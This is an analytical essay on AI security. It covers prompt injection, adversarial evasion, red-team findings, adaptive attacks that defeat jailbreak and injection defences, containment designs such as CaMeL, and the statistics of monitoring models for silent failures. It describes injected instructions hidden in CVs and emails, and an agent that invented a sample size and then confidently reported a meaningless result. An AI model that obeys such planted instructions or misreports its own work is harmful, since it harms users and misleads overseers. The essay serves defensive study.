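Australia's government responded to the Medicare breach with a review, and on 10 November it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The title of Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) suggests that reporting will be mandatory, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review creates no new duty. The government did not publish the review's findings, so its response does not explain why the portal's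 monitoring failed.

A reporting deadline would normally start when a company learns of an incident. It could have shortened the 30 days that OpenAI took to write to Services Australia, but not the 54 days before that. It might also discourage companies from searching their old records, since they would have to report any incidents they found. To avoid that, a law could also require companies to keep records of what their agents do on other people's systems and to search those records regularly.

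## The argument that machine learning needs its own protection

A duty to search an AI agent's old records would be a security measure written specially for AI. Security agencies, standards bodies and researchers have defended such measures in many documents, and the reasoning they share has four premises:

1. A machine learning component gets its behaviour from data and acts on whatever input it receives, so an attacker can use either as a way in.
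2. An attack of this kind can succeed without breaching any access control.
3. Developers cannot patch the weaknesses it exploits, or verify a repair, as they can with a flaw in code.
4. The failures it causes are often silent.

The conclusion is that conventional security is necessary for these components but not sufficient.

The premises are needed only to show that conventional security is not sufficient. It is clearly necessary, because someone with a stolen administrator's password can replace a model's weights without knowing anything about machine learning. An attack that breaches no access control shows that access controls alone are not enough. Unpatchable weaknesses and silent failures make this gap more serious, because a company may not notice the damage at once or be able to repair it permanently. A critic can accept every premise and still doubt that the gap matters much in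 practice, and most of the serious objections are of this kind.

### Data as a way in

Conventional programs depend on data too. A shop's website charges whatever price its database holds, so an intruder who edits the database changes what the site does without touching its code. If the first premise means only that a system's behavior depends on its data, it does not distinguish machine learning from conventional software.

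But the shop's owner can read the price list and see that a £900 laptop now costs £9. Developers can rarely check training data this way. Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023), in *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, write that there can be too much training data for people to check its quality by hand. Even someone who read every labelled email could not tell what weights the filter would learn. According to the NCSC, quoted in Tech Monitor, it is often hard or impossible to understand fully why a model does what it does, because its logic relies on data. The UK government, in its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), tells developers to record where and when they collected public training data, on the ground that they will probably discover any poisoning only after training, if at all.

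Malicious inputs are also an old problem, and programmers have long handled them with input validation, which means rejecting input that breaks a rule. *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, a 2023 article by Lai and Spring for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), is among the firmest arguments against treating AI as a special case. Yet it grants that inputs crafted to force a misclassification are "practically different" from the usual validation problem, even if the two are conceptually similar. These inputs look just like good ones, as did the readings from the hospital's faulty thermometer.

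### Attackers who crop a logo

Much of the research on evading models relies on gradients. A gradient lists how much the model's output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. For the toy image classifier, the gradient of the sum is the list of weights. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) doubt that criminals use gradients.

They began with a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from inputs crafted in this way. A security company then gave them data from its detector for phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages and passed them to human experts. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that attackers have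 known for decades. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) says some of these tricks involved cropping, masking or stretching a company's logo.

The results of a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors point to the same conclusion. The winning team needed only 320 queries to the detector but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure the effort of an attack in queries, which favors the winners' attack, but an attacker with little time might prefer the other one. Of the 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues found at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money.

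This is good evidence about what attackers find worth doing, but the researchers drew their phishing pages from cases in which the detector was unsure. A page that the detector confidently judged harmless would not have gone to the experts, so the sample could not have included the most successful evasions. The incident database has a similar limitation, because people can report only what they notice. On whether real attackers compute gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues say they "cannot prove it (yet)", and they call for forensic research that could.

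The objection persists in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which applies it to systems that watch a network for intruders. An outsider normally can't see such a system's weights or send it test queries, and the features it measures constrain one another, so it is hard to change one at will. The paper concludes that most defences against gradient attacks have large drawbacks there and little benefit, and that simple changes made blindly are the more practical threat.

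If all of this is right, it counts against spending heavily on one family of attacks, but the second premise doesn't depend on attackers using gradients. A criminal who stretches a logo until the detector becomes less certain needs no password and doesn't break into any system. Under the classification that Siva Kumar and colleagues used, this is the same kind of attack as adding calculated noise to an X-ray. Evidence that real attackers use simple tricks therefore supports the premise, since an easy attack that needs no break-in is a bigger problem for a defender than a difficult one.

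### What Microsoft's testers broke

Bullwinkel and colleagues belong to a team at Microsoft that attacks the company's own AI products to find their weaknesses. By October 2024, the team had tested over 100 products in more than 80 operations. It found that basic methods often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. One model that could read images usually refused harmful requests typed as text but often complied when the testers put the same instructions inside a picture.

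Some of the flaws had nothing to do with a model. An AI video-processing service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program, so an attacker could have reached the service's internal network by uploading a malicious file. The service responded with standard software fixes, updating FFmpeg and isolating it. Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite researchers who used the lengths of tokens in transit to reconstruct encrypted answers from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. Fixing that requires better encryption practice rather than more training.

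Other operations combined the two kinds of weakness. In one, the testers used handwritten prompts to learn the names of internal functions. They then hid instructions in material the model would read, causing it to write a script that called those functions, and they ran the script to extract private data. A team that tested only the model or only the conventional code would have missed part of this attack.

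The paper consists of lessons and five case studies, so it doesn't show what share of the flaws were conventional. The testers also weren't criminals, although they tried to act like them. They conclude that language models amplify existing security risks and introduce new ones, and they want testers to look for both.

Apruzzese and colleagues add that an attacker has to defeat a whole system, of which the model is only one part. They describe Facebook's spam detection as having four layers that mixed machine learning with other techniques. The upper layers could block most attacks, and only a few events reached the bottom layer, where deep learning helped most. They also point out that some such systems are invisible to attackers, who get no clear reply and may not know that a model is involved. A model that looks defenceless in a laboratory may therefore be fairly safe in use if the layers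 around it are good. A small firm that buys a chatbot and connects it directly to its mailbox doesn't have those layers.

### Why SQL injection was easier to fix

The most contested of the four premises concerns whether developers can patch a model's weaknesses. A comparison with SQL injection, one of the best-known flaws in conventional software, helps make this premise precise.

SQL is a language for querying databases. Suppose a web page lets suppliers look up an invoice by number, and the program builds its query by pasting in whatever the visitor types:

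SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = 1042

If a visitor types "1042 OR 1=1", the database reads the extra words as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the condition holds for every row, and the visitor gets every invoice in the company. A parameterised query prevents this. The programmer sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the blank, so nothing the visitor types can become part of the command. The database searches for an invoice whose number is "1042 OR 1=1" and finds none.

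In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the NCSC in December 2025, David C argues that no such cure exists for language models. One of his examples is a system that scores job applications. An applicant hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may obey. The developers can mark the CV as data, or train the model to prioritise their own instructions, but the model still receives everything as one stream of tokens and predicts the next token. He thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully prevent such attacks, and prefers to see the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without its privileges tricks into acting for them.

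Bullwinkel and colleagues are more hopeful, and expect today's prompt injections to "eventually become the buffer overflows of the early 2000s". In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data than its reserved memory can hold, and the excess spills into neighbouring memory, where an attacker may be able to get the computer to run it. Such flaws still exist, but layers of protection have made them much harder to exploit. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend protecting AI in a similarly gradual way, through repeated rounds of attack and repair, as Microsoft did when it trained its Phi-3 models.

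The two forecasts are closer than they look, because neither promises a complete cure, but they disagree about the comparison with buffer overflows. Engineers reduced buffer overflows partly by making computers enforce a distinction between data and instructions, and David C mentions processors that tag memory by purpose. A language model has no such distinction to enforce, so David C's account of the mechanism is more convincing for models built as they are today. Bullwinkel and colleagues may still be right about the trend, since attacks can become rarer without becoming impossible. They themselves advise developers to assume that a language model given untrusted input may produce *any* output.

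Nobody can verify conventional software completely either, but a programmer who uses parameterised queries everywhere removes one whole class of flaw, and a colleague can confirm this by reading the code. A model has no comparable code for a reviewer to check. UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for security in machine learning* reports the NCSC's warning that developers cannot verify a model under all input conditions, and that a model which keeps learning needs a new security assessment with every version.

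### Twelve defences against a determined attacker

In its 2022 principles, the NCSC cautioned that many defences for machine learning might be imperfect, or untested outside research. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tested 12 such defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). Some were meant to stop prompt injection, and the others to stop jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its maker's rules.

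For most of the defences, developers had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded. But they had usually tested against a fixed list of old attacks, or automated attacks not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead let the attacker adapt to each defence and use plenty of computing power.

| Type of defence | Number tested | Success rate of the adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
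| Extra wording that tells the model what to trust or refuse | 3 | Above 95% for all three |
| Training the model on examples of attacks | 3 | 96% for one, 100% for two |
| A separate detector that screens the text | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for one |
| A hidden test that the attacker is not supposed to know | 2 | 76% for one, rising to 95% when the attacker knew how it worked; above 80% for the other |

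(The last figure measures how accurately the model did the attacker's task instead of its own, so it isn't quite comparable. The researchers also warn against ranking the defences by these numbers, because they tested them on different tasks.)

In its original test, one of the defences that relied on training let through 2% of the attacks on a fixed list, but it let through 96% of the adapted ones. More than 500 people took part in a contest to beat the defences by hand. On a selected set of cases, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants, taken together, succeeded every time.

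Even the low figures from the fixed lists would be less reassuring than they seem. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of succeeding at least once. A defence that works well against a spammer who sends each company one message will therefore probably fail against someone who sends 300 variations to one company.

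The defences may still be useful despite these results. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be beaten, and deliberately did not measure how hard it was. Their attacker often had help that a criminal would lack, such as seeing a detector's confidence score after every attempt. In the hidden test, where the attacker had no inside knowledge, it was held to 76%, which suggests that secrecy helps, though not much. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can stop unsophisticated attacks, and if Apruzzese and colleagues are right, most real attacks are unsophisticated. A company can reasonably use such a detector, so long as it doesn't give the model access to anything on the assumption that the detector always works.

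### Do flawed models need CVE numbers?

A flaw found in a conventional product usually gets a CVE identifier, a public number that anyone running the product can look up to learn what is wrong and which versions are affected. EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's assistant, had one. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2021) presents a thought experiment about what would happen if flaws in machine learning routinely got CVE identifiers.

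Spring and colleagues mainly hoped for better communication. Academic researchers knew a great deal about flaws in learning algorithms, but the group saw no clear way for that knowledge to reach the people who run systems that use them. *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a Stanford University working paper, also supports extending the practice, partly because many organisations that adopt machine learning don't realise it is vulnerable.

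NVIDIA argues that models should rarely get identifiers. It would assign one only if a model had failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and if the problem were specific enough to that model for an identifier to help users fix it. It thinks almost all cases meet neither condition, because anyone with unrestricted access to any model can try to extract its data or feed it misleading inputs. NVIDIA supplies the AI industry and has an interest in keeping its products off a list of vulnerabilities. Its argument is still good for weaknesses that all models share, because an identifier for "can be fooled by altered images" would apply to every image classifier and wouldn't point users to a fix.

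The argument is weaker for a backdoor in one published model. The flaw is in a particular file, which users could replace with a clean one, and a register would help them greatly. EchoLeak is a similar case, because the flaw was in how one product connected a model to a company's mail, and Microsoft could repair that product.

If, as NVIDIA argues, most weaknesses belong to machine learning itself and not to any particular version of a model, then no new version will remove them. An opponent of special registers who argues this way concedes most of the third premise.

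### Building around a model that cannot be trusted

If developers cannot make a model reliable, they can still limit the damage it does. David C recommends using ordinary, predictable code to restrict what the system can do. David C also passes on a rule from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A company would not let a stranger forward its internal mail, so an assistant reading a stranger's email should not be able to forward it either.

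CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is a more elaborate version of the same idea. Suppose an assistant built this way has to pay a supplier's latest invoice.

1. A language model that sees only the user's request writes a plan as a short program. The plan is to find the invoice, read the amount and account number, and make the payment.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and picks out the amount and the account number. If the email also contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole mailbox, this model has no means of doing so, and the plan has no such step.
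3. The software around the models labels each value with its origin. The account number gets a label showing that it came from an outsider's email.
4. Before the payment goes out, ordinary code compares the labels with the company's rules. If a rule allows payments only to accounts on the supplier register, a fraudster's account number fails the check.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), an analysis of how companies could use the design, compares it with a sandbox, a closed environment that limits a program as a whole. If a sandbox allows the program to send email, an attacker can smuggle data out in a plausible-looking email. CaMeL checks each use of a tool separately, including where the data came from. It doesn't have to recognise the wording of an attack, so it is less exposed to the kind of adaptation that beat the 12 defences.

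The design also has weaknesses. CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of the programming language Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that features inherited from Python make it hard to analyse a plan without running it and prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. It proposes a smaller language built for security, with only simple conditions and loops that must end. Someone also has to write and update the company's rules. A supplier that really has changed banks will have its payment blocked, and an assistant that cannot change its plan in response to what it reads is less useful for open-ended work.

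More important for silent failure, these checks cover where a value came from and where it may go, but not whether it is true. If the email claims £9,000 for goods worth £900 and gives the supplier's real account number, the payment still passes the checks. Containment also does little for a component whose only job is to judge. The email filter has no tools to take away, and its wrong verdicts cause harm when a clerk believes them.

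For agents, though, containment is the best available answer to the problem of unpatchable models, and it consists almost entirely of conventional engineering. This gives some support to the view that AI security is mostly ordinary security done properly. But an engineer who treated the model as a normal, trustworthy component would not have built the checks that containment relies on.

### If ordinary software is silent too

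An opponent can easily answer the fourth premise by pointing to Horizon, the accounting software that corrupted the accounts of Post Office branches for years without an alarm. If failing silently were a reason for special protection, accounting software would need it too.

The premise holds in a narrower form, because an exact check is usually possible for conventional software but not for a model's judgement. A related reason, according to Bezombes and colleagues, is that a classifier has to trade one kind of mistake for another, so some wrong output is part of normal operation. They write that it remains hard to predict when the system will fail, "but it will eventually".

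Wrong output from a machine learning system becomes a security problem when an attacker can choose which mistakes happen. Without an attacker, it is often a quality problem that statisticians should handle. A filter that misses 2% of malicious mail at random lets through about one false invoice in 50, but an attacker who has learned which wording it misses can get nearly all of them through. The filter's measured average accuracy would still be correct for everybody else's mail.

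The argument also depends less on this premise than the premise's popularity suggests. A model can be stolen without a wrong output or a break-in, so model stealing alone would show that access controls are insufficient.

### "AI is a type of software system"

Lai and Spring object to the conclusion itself. They complain that people discuss AI with an air of mysticism when "AI is a type of software system", and they want its makers to start with established practice, such as keeping an inventory of every component, protecting the programs that open model files against malicious code, and assigning CVE identifiers to vulnerabilities. They describe AI as the "high interest credit card" of technical debt, which is the future work developers create when they take shortcuts.

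They accept that some problems specific to AI will remain after all this, but believe these matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure. An attacker who can break into the server a model runs on does not need to craft a clever input to change its output. The NCSC likewise reminds people who plan machine learning projects that the fundamentals of cyber security still apply.

Some invented figures show when this order of priorities is right. Suppose a fraudster wants to get a false invoice to a clerk. Breaking into the company's mail server would cost £20,000 in time and tools, while rewording the message until the filter accepts it would cost £300. If c_s is the cost of attacking through conventional software and c_m the cost of attacking through the model, a fraudster who cares only about cost pays

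min(c_s, c_m),

which here is £300. Raising the cost of a break-in to £50,000 would not make the fraud any dearer. If the mail server had an unpatched flaw that anyone could exploit for £50, however, money spent on the filter would be wasted until somebody patched the server.

Lai and Spring are right about every company in the second position, and there are probably many. Microsoft was one, because its video service used an old copy of FFmpeg. But their rule depends on the conventional route being easier, and it often isn't for an attacker who can send an email. A break-in also risks setting off an alarm, which makes the model a more attractive target still. As companies improve their conventional security, c_s rises, and the easiest way in is more likely to be through the model.

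Bezombes and colleagues take a position close to that of Lai and Spring. They write that AI is essentially software, so software security measures carry over, and that general standards for managing information security can reduce some of the risks if organisations get guidance on applying them to AI. But they also write that existing standards did not seem to cover tracing the origin of data and AI components, or measuring robustness, and that some techniques were still too immature to standardise. They were writing in March 2023, before most AI-specific standards existed.

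Neither document really contradicts the conclusion, because AI can need extra measures even if "AI is software". Aircraft control systems and payment systems are software too, and both have special rules. The remaining dispute is about how to spend additional money, and a general argument can't settle that for a particular company.

### Guidelines, codes and a law

Nearly all security agencies treat AI-specific risks as an addition to standard security threats. CISA and NCSC's *US-UK Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023) contain a section on why AI security is different, and describe "novel security vulnerabilities" to be considered alongside standard threats. CISA endorsed this view in the same year that Lai and Spring, writing for CISA, insisted that AI is software. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance on AI supply chains (2025) covers only what is unique to AI and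 machine learning, and refers readers to its general advice for the rest.

The UK government published a voluntary code for AI security in January 2025. It justified a separate code by citing "distinct differences" between AI and software, such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, yet it asks readers to treat the code as an addendum to its code for software. The 13 principles mix advice specific to AI with advice that applies to software in general.

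| Would suit almost any software | Written with machine learning in mind |
|---|---|
| Keep an inventory of assets | Record the source and date of public training data |
| Publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities | Limit the rate of queries, so that attackers find it harder to reverse engineer a model |
| Have a plan for incidents and recovery | Re-run evaluations on a released model before using it |
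| Grant only the permissions a system needs | Keep a log of changes to the system's prompts |

The government also advises organisations to recognise that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after they apply controls, which is the third premise. The government intended the code to become the basis of a European standard, and ETSI then published a technical specification, TS 104 223, followed by EN 304 223 in January 2026.

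In 2026 the NCSC returned to the subject with a paper on adversarial attacks. According to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*, the paper defines seven classes of attack, from poisoning to attacks on the hardware that runs a model, and matches them with eight goals an attacker might have. The NCSC still regards standard controls as the foundation, but says that weaknesses specific to machine learning often need dedicated measures, which are not yet mature or widely used.

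This agreement is weaker support for the argument than it looks, because the documents are not independent. The NCSC helped to write the 2023 guidelines, the UK code builds on those guidelines, ETSI's standard grew out of the code, and the NCSC's 2026 paper recommends both. 80% of respondents to the UK government's consultation endorsed its plan, but people who answer a consultation on AI security are likely to think the subject important. The agreement shows that the reasoning has persuaded officials, but the evidence for it still has to come from attacks, tests and incidents.

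The European Union has put a similar conclusion into law. Article 15 of its AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or in medical devices, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must guard against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause errors. The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

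Providers may need the time, because the law will require them to use protections that the NCSC considers immature. It will also be hard to tell who has complied. When Bezombes and colleagues examined the draft act, they found no standards for the skills and tools of the people who would assess compliance. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Lohn and colleagues urge governments to go beyond writing standards and provide places to test AI systems, or make audits possible. Given the results of Nasr and colleagues, an auditor would need to go beyond a fixed list of old attacks and try to break each system in ways its makers had not prepared for.

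## What monitoring can and cannot detect

An auditor who attacks a system learns how it can fail, but the company running it also needs to know when it is failing. A monitor can signal an otherwise silent failure only by comparing something it observes with something else.

| Method | What it examines | What it compares this with |
|---|---|---|
| Spot check | A sample of the model's answers | A person's judgement |
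| Second model | The model's answer | Another model's answer to the same input |
| Confidence threshold | The model's confidence in an answer | A fixed limit |
| Shift test | Recent inputs or scores | Inputs or scores from an earlier period |
| Delayed labels | Past answers | What turned out to be true |
| Fixed test inputs | Today's answers to a set of known cases | The right answers, or yesterday's answers |
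| Integrity check | The data, weights or settings in use | A record of what they should be |

### Finding 25 messages among a million

After the attack on the email filter, 25 malicious messages a day reach people's inboxes, along with about 999,000 harmless ones. The simplest monitor is a person who reads some of them. If that person checks 1,000 passed messages at random, the chance of finding at least one malicious message is

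1 − (1 − 25/999,025)^1,000 ≈ 2.5%.

After the attack, the check finds nothing on 39 days out of 40. Its chance of finding a miss on a given day is 2.5%, up from 2.0% before the attack, so finding one would be almost no evidence that anything had changed. To tell 25 misses a day from 20 with reasonable reliability, people would have to read every message from about two weeks of mail before the attack and two weeks after it.

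A second detector could narrow the search, but nearly all of its alerts could be false alarms. Suppose it examines everything the filter passed, catches 99% of the malicious messages and wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless ones. Each day it would flag about 25 malicious messages and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about one alert in 400 would be correct. At a minute per alert, checking them would take 167 hours of work each day.

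The detector still helps, because a person who reads 1,000 flagged messages instead of 1,000 random ones has a 92% chance of finding a malicious one. But the company already expected about 20 misses a day, so finding one does not show that an attack is under way. Improving the detector's sensitivity from 99% to 100% would hardly matter, but cutting its false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms a day, and one alert in five would be real.

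The 99% figure is also generous, since it applies to messages that have already got past one model. A second model trained on the same mail would probably miss many of them too. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) tested a method that trains two models on the same data with different random choices and estimates the error rate from how often they disagree. For natural variations on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the estimate was off by about 6 percentage points on average. For images of subgroups missing from the training data, it was off by 21 to 30 points, presumably because both models often made the same mistake. A second model is more useful if it uses different evidence, such as whether the company has ever paid the account named in an invoice.

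### Confidence and abstention

Most classifiers produce a confidence score with each answer, so a company can have a person review every answer that scores below a set threshold. Researchers say the model abstains on those cases. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) tested this idea on images, text and speech, and much of the later research builds on it.

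A classifier with K possible answers calculates a number z for each of them and turns these numbers into probabilities with the softmax formula,

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K)).

A model's confidence is the largest probability it assigns to any answer. These probabilities are calculated from exponentials of the model's raw scores, so a modest lead in raw score produces high confidence. With two possible answers, a lead of 3 gives a confidence of 95%. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a model that reads handwritten digits and found that its average confidence was 86% when it was wrong and 91% on images of random noise.

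The model was therefore badly calibrated, but its scores could still help rank answers, because right answers tended to score even higher than wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer outscored a randomly chosen wrong one 97% of the time. However, only 1.7% of the answers were wrong, so flagging even a small share of the right answers would produce many false alarms relative to real errors. Averaged over stricter and looser limits, about half of the flagged answers were wrong.

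Scores also work less well when new inputs differ only slightly from the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a model to label the parts of speech in Wall Street Journal articles and then gave it tweets and blog posts. Confidence distinguished words in tweets from words in the newspaper 80% of the time. For the blogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's, it managed only 61%, where guessing would give 50%. (Unfamiliar text is not necessarily text that the model gets wrong, and a blog that resembles a newspaper may cause few mistakes.)

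Later methods improved on the plain confidence score. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) cut the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted as familiar from 34.7% to 4.3%, while still accepting 95% of the familiar ones. But *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described the plain score as a general baseline that was not easy to beat.

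None of this helps much against an attacker who can influence the score. Suppose the company has someone review every message that the email filter scores between 0.3 and 0.5. The thief's message from a known correspondent scored 0.27, so nobody would review it. Lowering the limit to 0.2 would get that message reviewed, but a criminal who can test different wordings will keep trying until one scores 0.05.

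Language models are harder to monitor this way because the probability of a sentence depends on its wording as well as its truth. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues addressed this in a 2024 *Nature* paper by asking a model the same question several times, grouping the answers by meaning and measuring how widely they vary. If ten attempts to date a treaty produce seven different years, the model is probably making them up. But if the model learned a wrong year from its training data, all ten answers may agree and the method will miss the error.

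A model can also decline to answer. In *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI compared two of its models on a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

A ranking by accuracy alone would put o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers as the other model. OpenAI argues that tests which give no credit for declining to answer encourage developers to build models that guess. Both models are now old, but the comparison shows that an accuracy figure alone can leave out a large number of silent failures.

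Confident language in an agent's final report is an even less reliable sign that the result is correct. Jackson and Khan, of the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research organisation, describe an agent that looked up the averages and spreads of several groups but not how many cases each contained. It then ran a statistical test with an invented sample size of five, the number of boroughs. The code ran without error, and the agent reported a meaningless result with complete confidence. Ordinary software could have caught this mistake by checking whether each number in the calculation came from the data.

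### Testing for a shift

Another kind of monitor checks for distribution shift by testing whether the inputs have changed. It needs no labels, so it takes little effort to run. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several such tests.

The study used two collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and the other of animals and vehicles. The researchers altered the test images in ten ways, such as by adding noise, rotating the pictures, removing most examples of one digit or making changes designed to fool the classifier. Each alteration affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images concerned, depending on the run. Each detector then tested whether a sample of 10 to 10,000 images came from the same source as the originals, with false alarms limited to 5%.

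The best method overall compared the classifier's output probabilities on old and new images, rather than the images themselves. It applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to one class at a time. The test finds the largest gap, across all values s, between the share of old probabilities below s and the share of new probabilities below s. Testing ten classes gives ten chances of a false alarm, so the researchers required each test to meet a significance level of 0.05/10 = 0.005.

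| Shifts that the best method detected | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Small shifts | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Large shifts | 32% | 82% | 96% | 100% |
| Shifts affecting 10% of the images | 11% | 25% | 54% | 66% |

These results are encouraging for a camera that has slipped out of focus, but not for the email filter. If the company compares the scores of 1,000,000 messages from one day with 1,000,000 from another, the test needs a gap of about

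1.36 × √(2/1,000,000) ≈ 0.0019

to raise an alarm at the 5% level. About 1,900 messages would therefore have to move from one side of some score to the other. The attack moved five. Even if criminals had reworded all 1,000 of the day's malicious messages, the gap would have been at most 0.001.

A shift test can also detect shifts that do no harm. The handwritten digit collection comes divided into training and test images, supposedly at random, but the test found a difference between the two parts. Rabanser and colleagues traced this harmless difference partly to the sixes, which lean slightly further to the right in the training images. In another experiment, they trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one range of angles and tested it on photographs from other angles. The detector correctly reported a shift, although the classifier did just as well on the new angles.

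To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues trained another classifier to tell new images from old. They then labelled only the images that looked most typical of the new data and checked the original model's answers on those. This meant labelling between 0.1% and 1% of the images in the sample. A company whose email filter met a new language could similarly label the strangest few hundred messages and check the filter's decisions on them. A criminal would try to keep malicious mail out of that group, and the researchers do not offer their approach as a defence against worst-case attacks.

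### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the question

Garg and colleagues proved that no method can work out a model's accuracy from unlabelled data alone under every kind of shift. Even perfect knowledge of the old labelled data and the new inputs is not enough, because neither shows how the right answers now relate to the inputs.

Suppose a filter quarantines every message with a link and delivers the rest. In an old batch of 1,000 labelled messages, 100 were malicious, and 90 of those had links. Of the 900 harmless messages, 90 had links. The filter was right about 90 malicious and 810 harmless messages, an accuracy of 90%.

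In a new, unlabelled batch of 1,000 messages, 260 have links, up from 180. At least three explanations fit.

| What may have happened | Malicious messages with links | Malicious messages without links | Filter's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| More people send links, and a message with a link is as likely to be malicious as before | 130 of 260 | 9 of 740 | 86% |
| Criminals send twice as much mail, which looks the same as before | 180 of 260 | 20 of 740 | 90% |
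| Criminals have stopped using links, and newsletters have started | 0 of 260 | 100 of 740 | 64% |

The new inputs are identical in all three cases, so any formula that uses only those inputs must give the same estimate for each, and that estimate will be wrong for at least two of them.

The first two rows correspond to assumptions that would let the company calculate the answer. The first is covariate shift, in which the mix of messages changes, but the probability p(y|x) that a message x has true label y stays the same, and every new kind of message also occurred in the old data. The company can then reweight its old results to match the new mix. The second is label shift, in which the proportion of malicious mail changes, but malicious and harmless messages each look as they did before, so p(x|y) stays the same. The company can then work out the new proportion from the number of links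 and reweight its old results to match.

The two assumptions that make unlabelled data informative can each be reasonable when there is no attacker, but they are least safe when someone is trying to fool the model. Label shift might hold for a clinic during a flu outbreak, if more patients have flu but the symptoms are the same as usual. A criminal who rewords malicious mail to look harmless breaks both assumptions, because malicious mail no longer looks as it did and harmless-looking mail is more likely to be malicious.

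Garg and colleagues also developed a practical method for estimating the error rate on new data. It sets a confidence limit so that the share of old answers below the limit equals the known error rate, then uses the share of new answers below the limit as its estimate. If the old error rate was 5% and 9% of new answers are below the limit, the estimate is 9%. On natural variations of ImageNet, the better version of the method was off by only 0.8 percentage points on average. On subgroups missing from the training data, the average error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points. That was better than the other methods they tried, but too imprecise for a hospital that needs to know whether accuracy has fallen from 95% to 90%. The method would also count a reworded email with a confidently wrong score as correct, because its confidence would be above the limit.

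### Waiting for the right answers

Labels avoid this problem if the company can get enough of them. To compare accuracy in two periods, it needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

randomly chosen labelled cases in each period, where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives the company an 80% chance of noticing a real change.

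| Change to detect | Labelled cases needed in each period |
|---|---|
| Accuracy falls from 95% to 93% | About 2,200 |
| Accuracy falls from 95% to 94% | About 8,100 |
| The email filter's catch rate falls from 98% to 97.5% | About 13,800 malicious messages |

Detecting a drop half as large takes roughly four times as many labels. The number in the last row is roughly how many malicious messages the company receives in two weeks, and it has to include messages the filter missed, which somebody must first find.

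Sometimes labels arrive without extra work, but late. Suppose a bank's customers report fraudulent payments after 30 days, and the bank gets labels for 100 randomly chosen payments a day. If accuracy falls from 95% to 93% today, the first relevant labels arrive in 30 days, and the bank needs another 22 days to collect the 2,200 required to detect the drop. By then, 52 days have passed and the fraud may be over. Paying investigators to examine recent payments would remove most of the initial 30-day wait.

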